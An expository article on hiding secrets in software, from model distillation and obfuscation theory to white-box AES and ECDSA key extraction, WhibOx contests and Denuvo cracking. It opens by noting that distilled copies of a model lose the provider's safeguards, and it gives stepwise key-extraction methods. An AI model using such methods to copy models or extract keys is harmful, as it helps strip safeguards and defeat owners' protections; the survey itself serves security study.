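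According to Anthropic, a model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. The classifiers that check queries and replies certainly don't, because they run on the provider's machines. The model's tendency to refuse could carry over if the collected answers included refusals, but a distiller has good reason to leave those out. Anthropic also reports that in its own research, distillation helped student models progress towards dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. It gives no figures for that result.

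A distilled copy also does not improve when the original does. To keep up with each new release, the copier has to query the hosted service again, which gives the provider another chance to detect the campaign.

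## What theory says about hiding a secret inside a program

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Ideally, someone who holds the obfuscated program would learn no more from it than someone who can only send it queries. This goal is the opposite of what model extraction does, which is to turn query access into something close to possession. In the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman imagined a similar tool, a "one-way compiler" that would turn a readable program into an incomprehensible one. The best-known exact definition of obfuscation's goal came in 2001, in a paper that also proved that no method can meet it for every program.

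### The virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of the 2001 paper, set three conditions for an obfuscator O. If C is the original program, the obfuscated version O(C) must compute the same function. It may be larger and slower than C, but only polynomially so. It must also be a virtual black box, which means that whatever an efficient attacker can compute from O(C), a simulator could compute with query access to C alone. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program C,

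|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ ν(|C|)

The first term is the probability that the attacker, who holds the code, outputs 1, and the second is the same probability for the simulator S. The superscript C means S can query C but not read its code, and 1^|C| gives S only the length of C. The allowance ν shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the program's length, so it is practically zero for long programs.

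The attacker outputs a single bit, such as the answer to "is the first bit of the key a 1?". Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because attackers who could output anything could simply output the code they hold. A simulator could match that only if queries were enough to rebuild the program.

The formula compares possession with querying, but it assumes a very permissive hosted service, where the simulator can send as many queries as it has time for and nobody logs them or bans it. Even a perfect virtual black box would therefore give its holder unlimited, unobserved trials, which are enough to find a six-digit code.

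### A program that no obfuscator can hide

The proof uses two small programs that share two secrets, α and β, each a random string of, say, 128 bits. Program C returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros for any other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α for a limited number of steps, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who has the code of both programs can run D on C. D always returns 1, however thoroughly the programs are obfuscated, because obfuscation doesn't change the functions they compute. If C is replaced with a program Z that returns zeros for every input, D returns 0 unless β is itself all zeros, which has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance. The attacker can therefore distinguish C from Z with a single run.

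Someone with only query access can't tell C from a program that always returns zeros. C returns zeros unless they send α, and a random 128-bit string is far too long to guess. They can send programs to D, but they can't send C because they don't have it, and a program they write has almost no chance of returning β. No simulator limited to queries can match an attacker who has the code, so no obfuscator can make this pair of programs a virtual black box.

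Barak and colleagues then joined the two programs into one. The combined program takes an extra input bit and behaves as C if the bit is 0 and as D if it is 1. The attacker makes two copies, fixes the bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and runs the second copy on the first.

This is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, has a fixed input length, and the obfuscated circuit may be too large to fit into its own input. For circuits, the researchers gave D three new functions:

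- It hands out the bits of α in encrypted form.
- It takes two encrypted bits and returns the encrypted result of a logic operation on them, such as AND.
- It takes a list of encrypted bits and, if they decrypt to β, returns α.

The attacker now takes the encrypted bits of α and has D apply C's gates to them one at a time, which produces β in encrypted form. The attacker gives this to D and receives α. Someone without C's code can get the same encrypted bits of α, but does not know which operations lead to β.

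Barak and colleagues also made the program return the rest of its own source code when it receives α. Anyone with a working version, however scrambled, can then reconstruct the original in time roughly quadratic in that version's running time. Someone who can only query the program still learns practically nothing.

The construction for circuits needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these exist, but nobody has proved it. The proof that no efficient obfuscator can work for all circuits does not rely on this assumption, because an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

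### Signatures and encryption

The same trick works inside cryptographic schemes. Take any secure signature scheme with a private key SK, and let C now stand for one of the unobfuscatable programs. It has a property π(C), a string that anyone can compute from a working copy but that looks random to someone with only queries. The new scheme signs a message m with three items:

(the ordinary signature of m, C(m), SK ⊕ π(C))

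The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit so that either one masks the other. A customer of a hosted signing service sees only the masked private key and cannot remove the mask, so the scheme is as secure as before. But anyone who holds a program that produces these signatures can reconstruct C, compute π(C) and unmask the key.

Barak and colleagues built an encryption scheme with the same weakness, which defeats one version of an idea from Diffie and Hellman. Diffie and Hellman had hoped to take a cipher with a single secret key, obfuscate its encryption program and publish the result, so that anyone could encrypt but only the owner could decrypt. No obfuscator can make this work for every secure cipher. The idea may still work for some ciphers, and public-key encryption shows that people can safely publish certain encryption programs.

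The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator, a single method that turns every program into a virtual black box. It holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, if it has to hide only one bit, or if the obfuscated program may occasionally give a wrong answer. But it doesn't show that secrets can be extracted from every obfuscated program. Barak and colleagues called their own counterexample "somewhat contrived", and engineers would have no reason to attach a masked private key to every signature.

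Restricting obfuscation to simple programs doesn't help much. If factoring large numbers is hard, even some circuits with a small, constant number of layers can't be obfuscated. The counterexample is about as complex as an ordinary pseudorandom function, a basic component of many ciphers, so a class of programs too simple to contain it would also exclude much of cryptography.

### A password check that can be hidden

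Obfuscation does work for some useful programs. One example is a point function, such as a password check, which returns 1 for one secret input and 0 for every other. A simple way to obfuscate it is to store only a random salt and the hash of the correct password with that salt. The program hashes whatever the user types with the same salt and compares the result with the stored hash.

Suppose the hash behaves like a random function, so that nobody can predict a value without computing it. A simulator that can only use the login page can then imitate the stored file. It invents a salt and a hash value and shows them to the attacker. Each time the attacker hashes a guess, the simulator types that guess into the login page. It returns the invented hash value if the page accepts the guess, and a new random value otherwise. The attacker can't distinguish this from the real file, so they can't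 learn anything from the file that they couldn't learn from the login page.

Real hash functions only approximate random ones. Barak and colleagues trace the work on point functions to a 1997 paper by Canetti, whose special hash functions were meant to avoid assuming a truly random function. In either case, the guarantee limits what each guess reveals but not how many guesses an attacker can make, so the attacker can still guess a weak password offline.

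The guarantee can also fail if the attacker knows something else about the secret, which cryptographers call auxiliary input. Program C in the proof is a point function that returns β instead of 1, and by itself it can be hidden in much the same way as a password. But if the attacker already has D, and D's code hides α and β, they can learn something from C's code that they couldn't learn by querying C, because they can run D on that code.

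A stricter definition requires an obfuscated program to stay a virtual black box even when the attacker has auxiliary input. According to Barak and colleagues, Goldwasser and Kalai later found that this is impossible for some natural functions that cryptographers use, not only for contrived ones. The stricter definition is closer to practice, because an attacker who studies a console or a game often also has earlier versions, updates and other products by the same maker, any of which may contain related secrets.

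### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their theorem does not rule out. Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, applies to pairs of programs that have the same size and compute the same function. For any such pair C₁ and C₂, and any efficient attacker A,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ν(|C₁|)

For example, one program might calculate (x + y)² − (x − y)² and another 4xy. These are always equal, and after obfuscation nobody should be able to tell which program was the original. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this by listing all circuits of a given size in a fixed order and choosing the first that computes the right function. It would therefore turn both programs into the same circuit. Getting a similar effect in a reasonable time is difficult.

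If any obfuscator can hide a program's key, iO can hide it too, provided the program is first padded with enough useless code. This follows from the definition of iO, even though the definition doesn't mention secrets. Suppose another obfuscator, O′, hides the key in a program C. If C is padded until it is as large as O′(C), the two programs have the same size and function, so their iO versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who could find the key in the iO version of the padded program could therefore also find it in the iO version of O′(C). But anyone who has O′(C) can apply iO to it themselves, so they could find the key too, which contradicts the assumption that O′ hides it.

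An efficient iO scheme is therefore at least as good as any other obfuscator, apart from the extra size. Goldwasser and Rothblum later defined a closely related notion, best-possible obfuscation, which requires that the obfuscated program reveal no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour. If no program with that behaviour can hide the key, as with the counterexample, iO can't hide it either. The definition gives no way to tell which programs have keys that can't be hidden.

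iO would clearly help a developer sell a limited version of a program, as *Describe an example of indistinguishability obfuscation or functional encryption* explains. The developer could block some features in the interface, but an attacker might unblock them. Carefully removing the code would be safer, but it takes a long time and can introduce bugs. The version with blocked features and the version without their code behave the same, so if the developer padded them to equal size, iO would make them indistinguishable. The developer could then block the features, apply iO and ship the result, with as much protection as if they had removed the code before obfuscating.

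### From a proof to a working program

The first mathematical candidate for iO appeared in 2013. Many others followed, but attackers broke a large number of them or the new assumptions they relied on. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020), the researchers gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. They later reduced these to three, as Jain, Lin and Sahai explain in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022):

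- It is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when a small random share of the answers is wrong.
- A simple circuit can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- A certain problem in groups built from elliptic curves is hard. Cryptographers introduced this assumption in 2004 and have used it widely since.

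The construction starts with functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one chosen function of encrypted data and learn nothing else about the data. A further transformation turns this into iO. Jain and colleagues consider the question of whether iO can exist largely answered, but a quantum computer would break their scheme. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call the existence of quantum-resistant iO the main open question in the field. Current candidates use problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They all depend on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

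Sahai told Communications of the ACM that the scheme's overhead is too high to be worth estimating. The magazine also describes a 2016 paper that obfuscated a point function with a secret of only 80 bits, using techniques now considered insecure. The obfuscated function needed more than 10 GB of memory and three minutes for each run. A salted hash can hide a point function and run in about a microsecond or less, because it has to hide only this one type of function.

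*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) still describes iO as "far from practical". It replaces the transformation from functional encryption with matrix multiplications, which it estimates makes this step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated running time. Even if it took a billionth of a second, the whole evaluation would last more than 10²⁴ seconds, or over 3 × 10¹⁶ years. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin expects running times longer than the lifetime of the universe, even with modest security settings, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography’s Ultimate Challenge*.

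Measurements exist for much smaller examples. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, written after an interview with two members of the Diamond iO project, reports that a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours to obfuscate and produce a 50 GB file. If the four bits are the circuit's input, 16 queries would reveal everything it does, and a table with 16 entries could replace it. The prototype was also incomplete. Its limitations, according to Suegami's *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), include that it encrypts only a fixed key instead of the whole circuit and that its security settings might be too optimistic.

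The project belongs to PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation. PSE's roadmap for 2026, *Machina iO*, scheduled the first program with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter and called this the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table.

Adding secure hardware makes the problem much easier. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) obfuscated a standard test circuit, C-17, with very little overhead by assuming a tamper-proof device that holds a secret key. But C-17 has only five inputs and six gates, so 32 queries are enough to copy its behaviour. The method also replaces the problem of hiding a program with the problem of protecting a device in the attacker's hands.

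### What follows for copy protection

The 2001 theorem shows that some programs can't be virtual black boxes. People sometimes conclude from it that digital rights management (DRM), which restricts how customers use or copy a product, is impossible, but nobody has shown that a particular game or film player is one of those programs. The theorem doesn't help the makers of DRM either, since their products come with no proof that they hide anything.

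A program can also meet the definition of a virtual black box when queries reveal everything about it. Barak and colleagues point out that a program is trivially easy to obfuscate if queries are enough to reconstruct it exactly. The developer queries it, rebuilds it from the answers and ships the rebuilt version, which cannot contain anything that the queries did not reveal. A logistic model that returns exact confidence values therefore meets the definition, even though any customer can copy it.

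Code lifting is a more serious problem for DRM, because a pirate usually wants a working game and doesn't need to know its key. Even a perfectly obfuscated game would run on any machine it was copied to. Obfuscation could stop the pirate from removing a check on the licence and the machine's serial number, but the program receives both as inputs, and someone who controls another machine can supply the same ones there. A film player has a similar weakness, since its output is the film, which a pirate can record. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin also says obfuscation alone cannot stop people from copying a program. Even if universal obfuscators existed, copy protection would therefore also need something the attacker cannot copy, such as a secure chip or a server.

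Working iO could help pirates remove watermarks. Some makers put a different hidden mark in each customer's copy so that they can trace a leak. If the mark does not change what the program does, a pirate could make it unreadable by applying iO to the marked copy, because the result would be indistinguishable from an obfuscated, unmarked copy of the same size. Barak and colleagues proved that iO and this type of watermark cannot both exist, even if the watermark only has to survive occasionally. A mark that changes the program's answer to some secret input could survive, because the marked and unmarked copies would no longer compute the same function.

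The definitions also don't measure how long an attack takes in practice. They classify attacks as efficient or inefficient by how the work grows with the size of the program, so an efficient attack could still take a skilled person several months. A tool that caused such a delay would fail every definition above, but it could still be worth buying for a publisher that earns much of a game's revenue in the first weeks after release.

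Researchers who study commercial protection largely ignore the cryptographic kind. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) leaves it out because it is far from ready for general use. The paper also notes that the strength of practical tools is hard to measure because attackers have so many techniques to choose from. Evidence about those tools has to come from attempts to break them, and some of it is discouraging. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 contest for programs that hide a cipher key, in which attackers broke all 97 entries before the closing date.

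## White-box cryptography and how its keys were extracted

White-box cryptography is software that encrypts, decrypts or signs with a built-in key and tries to hide that key from whoever runs it. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* that its main uses, film players and payment apps, face different attackers. A film service encrypts its films and puts the decryption key inside the player, so the likely attacker is a customer who wants to extract the key and share it. A payment app stores encrypted credentials on the user's phone, and the attacker is a third party, such as someone who has installed malware on the phone to spend the user's money.

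An ordinary program exposes its key in memory while using it, and malicious software can find the key by searching for data that look unusually random. Secure hardware avoids this problem, but app makers can't count on every device having it.

### A cipher made of scrambled tables

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a very widely used cipher, encrypts 16 bytes at a time, using ten rounds with a 128-bit key. Each round combines every byte with a byte of key, replaces the result using a public table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, and mixes them in groups of four. The last round skips the mixing.

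In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002), Chow, Eisen and colleagues at Cloakware, a Canadian software-protection company, rewrote AES as a set of lookup tables. A single table listing the output for every possible input would reveal nothing that queries don't, but it would take up 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes, so they used about 3,000 small tables.

They began by merging the key with the substitution step. For each byte position in each round, they defined a table

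T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

where x is the incoming byte, k is the key byte and S is the S-box. This removes k from view but doesn't protect it. Entry 0 of the table is S(k), and since the S-box is public and reversible, anyone can look up which k gives that value.

The next step was to scramble each table's output with a random one-to-one substitution, called an encoding, and build the reverse substitution into the next table. If X and Y are consecutive steps and F, G and H are encodings, the program stores

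X′ = G ∘ X ∘ F⁻¹ and Y′ = H ∘ Y ∘ G⁻¹

where ∘ means that the function on the right comes first. Running X′ and then Y′ gives H ∘ Y ∘ X ∘ F⁻¹, because G⁻¹ undoes G.

A toy version uses only the values 0 to 3, with sums that wrap round after 3. The first step adds a secret 1, the second adds 2, and G turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 2, 0, 3, 1. With no other encodings, the first stored table is 0, 3, 1, 2 and the second is 3, 1, 2, 0. The first table turns an input of 0 into 0, and the second turns that result into 3, which is correct because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. But the first table alone doesn't reveal the secret, since a secret 2 with a different G would produce the same four numbers.

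Wider encodings hide more but need much more space. Combining two scrambled bytes needs a table with 65,536 entries, so Chow and colleagues scrambled the two 4-bit halves of each byte separately, which needs only 256 entries per table. To compensate, they added linear mixing, in which each stored bit combines several real ones. The program occupies 770,048 bytes and makes 3,104 lookups per encryption, compared with 4,352 bytes of tables and about 300 operations for a conventional version.

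The program also takes scrambled input and returns scrambled output. Another part of the application, or a remote server, adds and removes this scrambling, known as external encodings. Someone who copies only the cipher code therefore gets a program that doesn't compute AES.

Chow and colleagues noted that the impossibility theorem for obfuscation, published a year earlier, left open whether a cipher like AES can be hidden. They promised "neither perfect protection nor long-term guarantees" and recommended replacing the software regularly. They estimated that searching all possible encodings of the weakest type of table would take about three days on a 1 GHz processor, if an attacker could recognise the right one.

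### Removing the encodings

At a conference in 2004, three researchers from France Télécom presented an attack that avoids this search. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005) describe it in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*. Single tables reveal little, so they studied all the tables that carry out one round together. Within a round, each output byte depends on four input bytes. The attacker keeps three of them constant, varies the fourth, x, and watches one output byte:

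y = Q(a(x) ⊕ c)

Here Q is the unknown encoding of the output, a(x) covers everything that happens to x on the way, including the key, and c depends on the three constant bytes. The attacker then changes one of the constants, which changes c, and obtains a second function. Going backwards through the first function and forwards through the second gives

f(y) = Q(Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ b)

where b is the difference between the two values of c. The key and the rest of a(x) have cancelled out, leaving only the encoding.

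There are 256 of these functions, one for each b. The attacker can write out all of them as tables but doesn't know which table belongs to which b. Applying the function for b and then the one for b′ gives the function for b ⊕ b′, so the tables combine in a known pattern. The attacker picks eight tables that generate all the others, labels them as the eight single bits, and works out the remaining labels. This reveals Q except for an affine part, which is a linear transformation plus a constant. The next round starts by undoing Q, so the attacker also learns that round's input encoding except for an affine part.

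The affine part is much easier. The mixing step of AES multiplies bytes only by 1, 2 or 3 in the cipher's own arithmetic, so comparing several outputs that share an input gives linear equations for most of the unknowns. For the rest, the attacker tries all 65,536 combinations of two byte values. The S-box is so far from linear that only the right combination leaves an affine function. That function is the input encoding combined with a key byte. The attacker already knows the encoding from the end of the previous round, and removing it leaves the key byte.

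An attacker can recover a whole key by analysing three consecutive rounds, which takes at most about 800 million steps (under 2³⁰). Billet and colleagues tested the main parts of the attack with a working program. The attack works despite the external encodings and depends little on their details.

*White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) lists attacks on several designers' attempts to repair the scheme. In 2010, researchers broke a version with added perturbations in about 2¹⁷ steps, and in 2012, researchers broke a 2009 design in about 2³² steps. A third design varied the cipher's internal arithmetic, but in 2013 researchers showed that it was equivalent to the original, which they could by then break in 2²² steps. By 2019, researchers had broken every published white-box design for AES and its predecessor DES.

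### Finding the key without understanding the design

These attacks work only if the attacker knows which table does what. Companies that sell white-box software keep their designs secret and add ordinary obfuscation, so the attacker may face a lot of reverse engineering first. In 2016, Bos and colleagues introduced differential computation analysis, which avoids most of that work. For AES, it has five steps:

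1. Run the program under a tool that records which memory addresses it uses and what it reads or writes there.
2. Plot the record and count the repeating patterns. Ten suggest AES with a 128-bit key, while 16 suggest DES.
3. Turn off the operating system's shuffling of memory addresses, so that records from different runs line up. Then record the first round for a few dozen to a few thousand random inputs.
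4. Guess one byte of the key. For each input, calculate one bit of what the S-box would return if the guess were right, and sort the records into two groups according to that bit.
5. Average each group at every point in the record and subtract one average from the other. A large difference at any point supports the guess.

Each key byte has 256 possible values, so testing each byte separately takes 4,096 guesses for all 16 bytes instead of 2¹²⁸. If the program stored the predicted bit openly, the right guess would give a difference of 1 between the two groups' averages at that point. With 1,000 records, the averages of two randomly chosen groups would typically differ by only about 0.03.

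Encodings are meant to prevent this, but 4-bit encodings are too small to do so reliably. A 4-bit half has 16 possible values, and the predicted bit is 1 for eight of them. Because the encoding is one-to-one, any chosen bit of the scrambled half is also 1 for exactly eight values. Let m be the number of values for which both bits are 1. If all values are equally common, the scrambled bit averages m/8 in the group where the predicted bit is 1 and (8 − m)/8 in the group where it is 0, so the averages differ by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The scrambled bit reveals nothing only if m = 4, which has about a 38 percent chance for a random encoding.

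Linear mixing by itself is a better defence, but the original attack can still extract the key if at least one bit stored in the table is unmixed. Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues therefore developed a generalised version that doesn't need an unmixed bit and also works when a program uses both kinds of scrambling.

Since the late 1990s, engineers have used the same statistics to extract keys from measurements of smart cards' power consumption. Those measurements are noisy and add together bits that move at the same time, whereas a software record is exact and shows each bit separately.

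The attacker must be able to run the program repeatedly without restriction and observe everything it does, but needs to know very little about its design. The number of runs is modest, and many hosted services would let a customer send a few thousand queries, but that customer would not have the record of memory accesses. The attack also needs the real inputs or the real outputs, so it fails if a server adds and removes the encodings at both ends. This arrangement has limited practical use because a film player, for example, has to produce a film that its customer can watch.

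An attacker with a copy can also use differential fault analysis, which involves changing a value partway through an encryption and comparing the faulty output with the correct output for the same input. The difference between the outputs depends on the key, so the attacker can work out the key from enough pairs. This requires physical interference with the chip on a smart card, but in software the attacker can change the value with a debugger or edit the program file. The method doesn't work if an external encoding hides the output.

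Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues used these two methods to extract keys from four publicly available white-box programs. They also released their tools, which later attackers could use without much knowledge of cryptography.

### The WhibOx contests

WhibOx is a series of public contests in which designers submit source code with a hidden key and attackers try to extract the key. The organisers started it because secure designs were hard to find, and some companies were relying on secret, home-made ones.

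In the 2017 contest, which was for AES, attackers broke all 94 entries, and only 13 lasted more than a day. According to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), an entry that survived n days earned n(n + 1)/2 points. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg won with 406 points, which corresponds to 28 days. The runner-up's 78 points correspond to 12 days. Attackers have also broken contest entries inspired by indistinguishability obfuscation.

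Biryukov and Udovenko won again in 2019, with 3,308 points against 728 for the next designer (WhibOx, 2019). The new rules gave more points to faster and smaller programs, so the scores no longer translate directly into days. Three entries were still unbroken when the contest closed, but attackers extracted their keys a few weeks later.

In 2021, the organisers switched to ECDSA, a signature scheme. A white-box program can't rely on a random number generator, because an attacker can replace its output with a constant. Every signature would then use the same k, the mistake that exposed Sony's PlayStation 3 key. The program therefore has to calculate k from the message, using a function whose results look random.

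Signing the same message twice then gives the same k, and this makes a simple fault attack possible. As before, s = (z + r·d)/k modulo n, where z stands for the message and d is the private key. The attacker signs the message once normally and once with an error that changes r to r̃ and therefore s to s̃. Subtracting the two equations removes z:

s − s̃ = (r − r̃)·d/k, so α = (r − r̃)/(s − s̃) = k/d

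The attacker can calculate α from the two signatures, and the equation for s then gives the key:

d = z/(α·s − r)

In the PlayStation 3 example, n was 23, z was 14 and the signature was (9, 20). Suppose an error changes r from 9 to 4, which makes s̃ equal to 13. Then α = 5/7 = 4, because 4 × 7 = 28 leaves 5 when divided by 23. Next, α·s − r = 80 − 9 = 71, which leaves 2. The key is 14/2 = 7, the same as before.

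Contestants broke all 97 entries within 35 hours, according to *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022), or 33 hours, according to *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures* (Bauer, Drexler and colleagues, 2022). They recorded 898 successful breaks, about nine per entry. The winning designers, from KU Leuven and Eindhoven University of Technology (WhibOx, 2021), had turned the signature calculation into a series of scrambled equations.

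Many entries had more basic faults than a badly hidden key. Barbu and colleagues had each program sign up to 32,896 chosen values and found repeated values of k in 60 percent of the entries. An attack on less obvious patterns in k broke 72 percent. Like the calculation of Sony's key, both attacks need only the signatures. In 32 percent of the entries, the researchers found the key, or a number that revealed it, by logging what the program passed to a standard arithmetic library. (The percentages overlap because many entries had several faults.)

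The team did not use differential computation analysis. Programs could run for up to three seconds, so a full record of one run could fill several gigabytes. Choosing a shorter section to record would have required the reverse engineering that the method is supposed to avoid.

Bauer and colleagues caution that the rules seemed to favour attackers. The limits on running time, program size and memory made heavy obfuscation nearly impossible. Attackers also received the source code, whereas in a commercial product they would have to find the signing code inside a much larger compiled program. The contest results are good evidence about the mathematical designs, but they probably understate how long a whole product would withstand attack.

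The organisers chose ECDSA again in 2024. According to WhibOx (2024), the security company IDEMIA's best design scored highest, with 224 points, compared with 20 for the 2021 winner. A team of staff from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and an independent researcher came second with 160. The same two groups led the attackers' table with their scores swapped, so each apparently broke the other's best design. If the scoring rule stayed the same and the programs were about equally efficient, the 2024 winner lasted about 3.3 times as long as the 2021 winner, or at most about five days.

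### Keys in working products

Many streaming services use Google's Widevine system to protect their films. Its highest security level, L1, decrypts in a trusted execution environment, while the lowest, L3, relies on software alone. In January 2019, the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had used differential fault analysis to extract a key from L3's white-box AES after a few evenings of work. In 2020, Tomer Hadad published a browser extension that decrypted Widevine's film keys with a private key he had extracted from the desktop version of L3.

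Streaming services commonly send L3 players only lower-resolution video and reserve the best quality for devices with secure hardware. A service can also encrypt each resolution with a different key, so that the key to a low-quality version doesn't decrypt the others. Google can replace a compromised player with a new version that contains new keys, and refuse requests from the old one. These measures don't protect films that people have already decrypted.

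Even a program that hides its key perfectly is open to code lifting, so Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues consider protection against key extraction alone nearly worthless for most uses. They discuss several additional defences:

- The designer can make the program very large and ensure that it stops working if any part is missing, which makes it harder to share online. This is a poor fit for phones.
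- The designer can watermark each customer's copy. This may discourage film pirates, but a payment app's owner has no reason to leak it.
- The designer can bind the program to one device, so that it works only with answers from hardware in that device.
- The designer can bind the cipher to an application that first checks a password, although an attacker who controls the phone might record the password.

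The researchers consider binding the program to a device central, and they show that it can protect even some artificial ciphers that no software-only white-box program could. But an attacker with access to the device, for instance through malware on a phone, can use its hardware without copying it.

Vendors of white-box software know that their products offer no long-term defence, as Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues acknowledge. The vendors compensate with secret designs, regular updates and server checks. Secrecy helps against attacks that require knowledge of the tables, like the one from 2004, but much less against attacks that use memory records or faults. If Buchanan's account is accurate, secrecy did not delay him for long even with a widely used product.

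Regular updates are useful if each new version arrives before attackers have broken the last one, and if the protected material soon loses its value. Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues give the example of a live football broadcast, which few people will pay to watch a week later. A film keeps its value for years. Updates are also hard to enforce on devices that seldom connect to the internet, and automated attacks reduce the effort needed to break each new version.

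Server checks are most useful for payments. Someone who extracts a payment app's key offline still has to send each transaction to a bank, which can limit the amount, compare it with the owner's usual spending, or block the account. A film player that works without a connection has no such check, so anyone who has its key can decrypt every film the key opens.

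## Denuvo and protection measured in days

A computer game loses its value more slowly than a live football match but much faster than a film, so a protection that fails after three months may still be worth its price. Denuvo Anti-Tamper is the best-known product that publishers buy to delay pirated copies. An Austrian company introduced it in 2014 with the game *FIFA 15*, and the security firm Irdeto bought that company in 2018. The usual measure of such a product is its time to crack, the number of days between a game's release and the first copy that runs without the protection.

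### A licence built into the game's calculations

Denuvo keeps its design secret, so what outsiders know about it comes mostly from people who have taken protected games apart. When a customer first starts a game, the software collects details of the computer and sends them to a server. If the customer owns the game, the server returns a licence ticket that works only on a computer with those details. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, customers get a limited number of activations, and games have to contact the server again periodically. The server's part of the protection works like a hosted service, but everything else ships to the customer.

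Denuvo makes calculations inside the game depend on the ticket, because an attacker could simply delete a check that happened in only one place. Suppose a routine has to multiply a number by 3. Instead of storing the 3, the protected version takes the value 17 from the ticket and subtracts 14, a value it reads from the computer's hardware. On a computer whose hardware value is 20, the same ticket gives −3. The game then goes wrong, perhaps much later and far from the routine that caused the error. The real calculations are much more complicated, but the attacker similarly has to find every such routine and put the right number back.

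Denuvo obfuscates these routines and converts some of them into instructions for an invented processor, which an interpreter inside the game runs. An ordinary disassembler can't decode this virtualised code until the analyst has worked out what the invented instructions do. The protection also interferes with debuggers. Antipov explains in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* that an attacker who has understood one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks and many false branches. But virtualised code runs more slowly than ordinary code, so developers can't protect a whole game this way.

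### Why each game needs its own crack

A Denuvo crack consists of corrections to one game's routines, whereas the original Xbox key worked on every console. The next game has different routines and values, and often a newer version of the protection. But once someone cracks a game, everyone else can use the same crack for that game.

Some of the work does carry over from one crack to the next. In March 2026, an anonymous cracker called voices38 announced that their tools for Denuvo's 2024 version were ready and that they would work on the 2025 version next (GSMinfo, *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo*, 2026). That spring, voices38 removed the protection from *Resident Evil Requiem*, less than a month after doing the same for *Doom: The Dark Ages*. According to Maruccia's *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack* (2026), voices38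 found it their hardest job so far, although the protection had only two features that *Doom*'s lacked.

Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that by September, voices38 was fast enough to release five cracks in one day. Someone with tools for one version of Denuvo can evidently crack many of the games that use it. Irdeto therefore has to keep changing the protection, and the changes help only games that publishers have not yet released or are willing to update.

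### What a delay is worth

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, estimated how a game's revenue loss depends on when its Denuvo protection is cracked in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published online in 2024. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, a large online game store, between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Study* (2024), he estimated that a crack in the first week costs a game about 20 percent of its revenue and a crack after six weeks about 5 percent, while the loss after 12 weeks is close to zero.

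If L(t) is the share of revenue lost to a crack in week t, and R is what the game would have earned without one, delaying the crack from week t₁ to week t₂ is worth

R · (L(t₁) − L(t₂))

For a game that would have earned $10 million, delaying the crack from week one to week six saves about $1.5 million, or $300,000 a week. Delaying it further to week 12 saves about $500,000, or $83,000 a week. After that, the publisher gains almost nothing from the protection. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", by which he means more than three months.

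Press accounts differ on the average effect on revenue. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes the study's statement that Denuvo protects total revenue "by a mean of 15% and a median of 20%". Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average loss of 19 percent, and heise online's *Games* treats the 15 and 20 percent as losses over the first 12 weeks only. The HotHardware figures are the safest guide because they are quoted from the study. A publisher deciding how long to pay for protection needs the week-by-week estimates more than the average.

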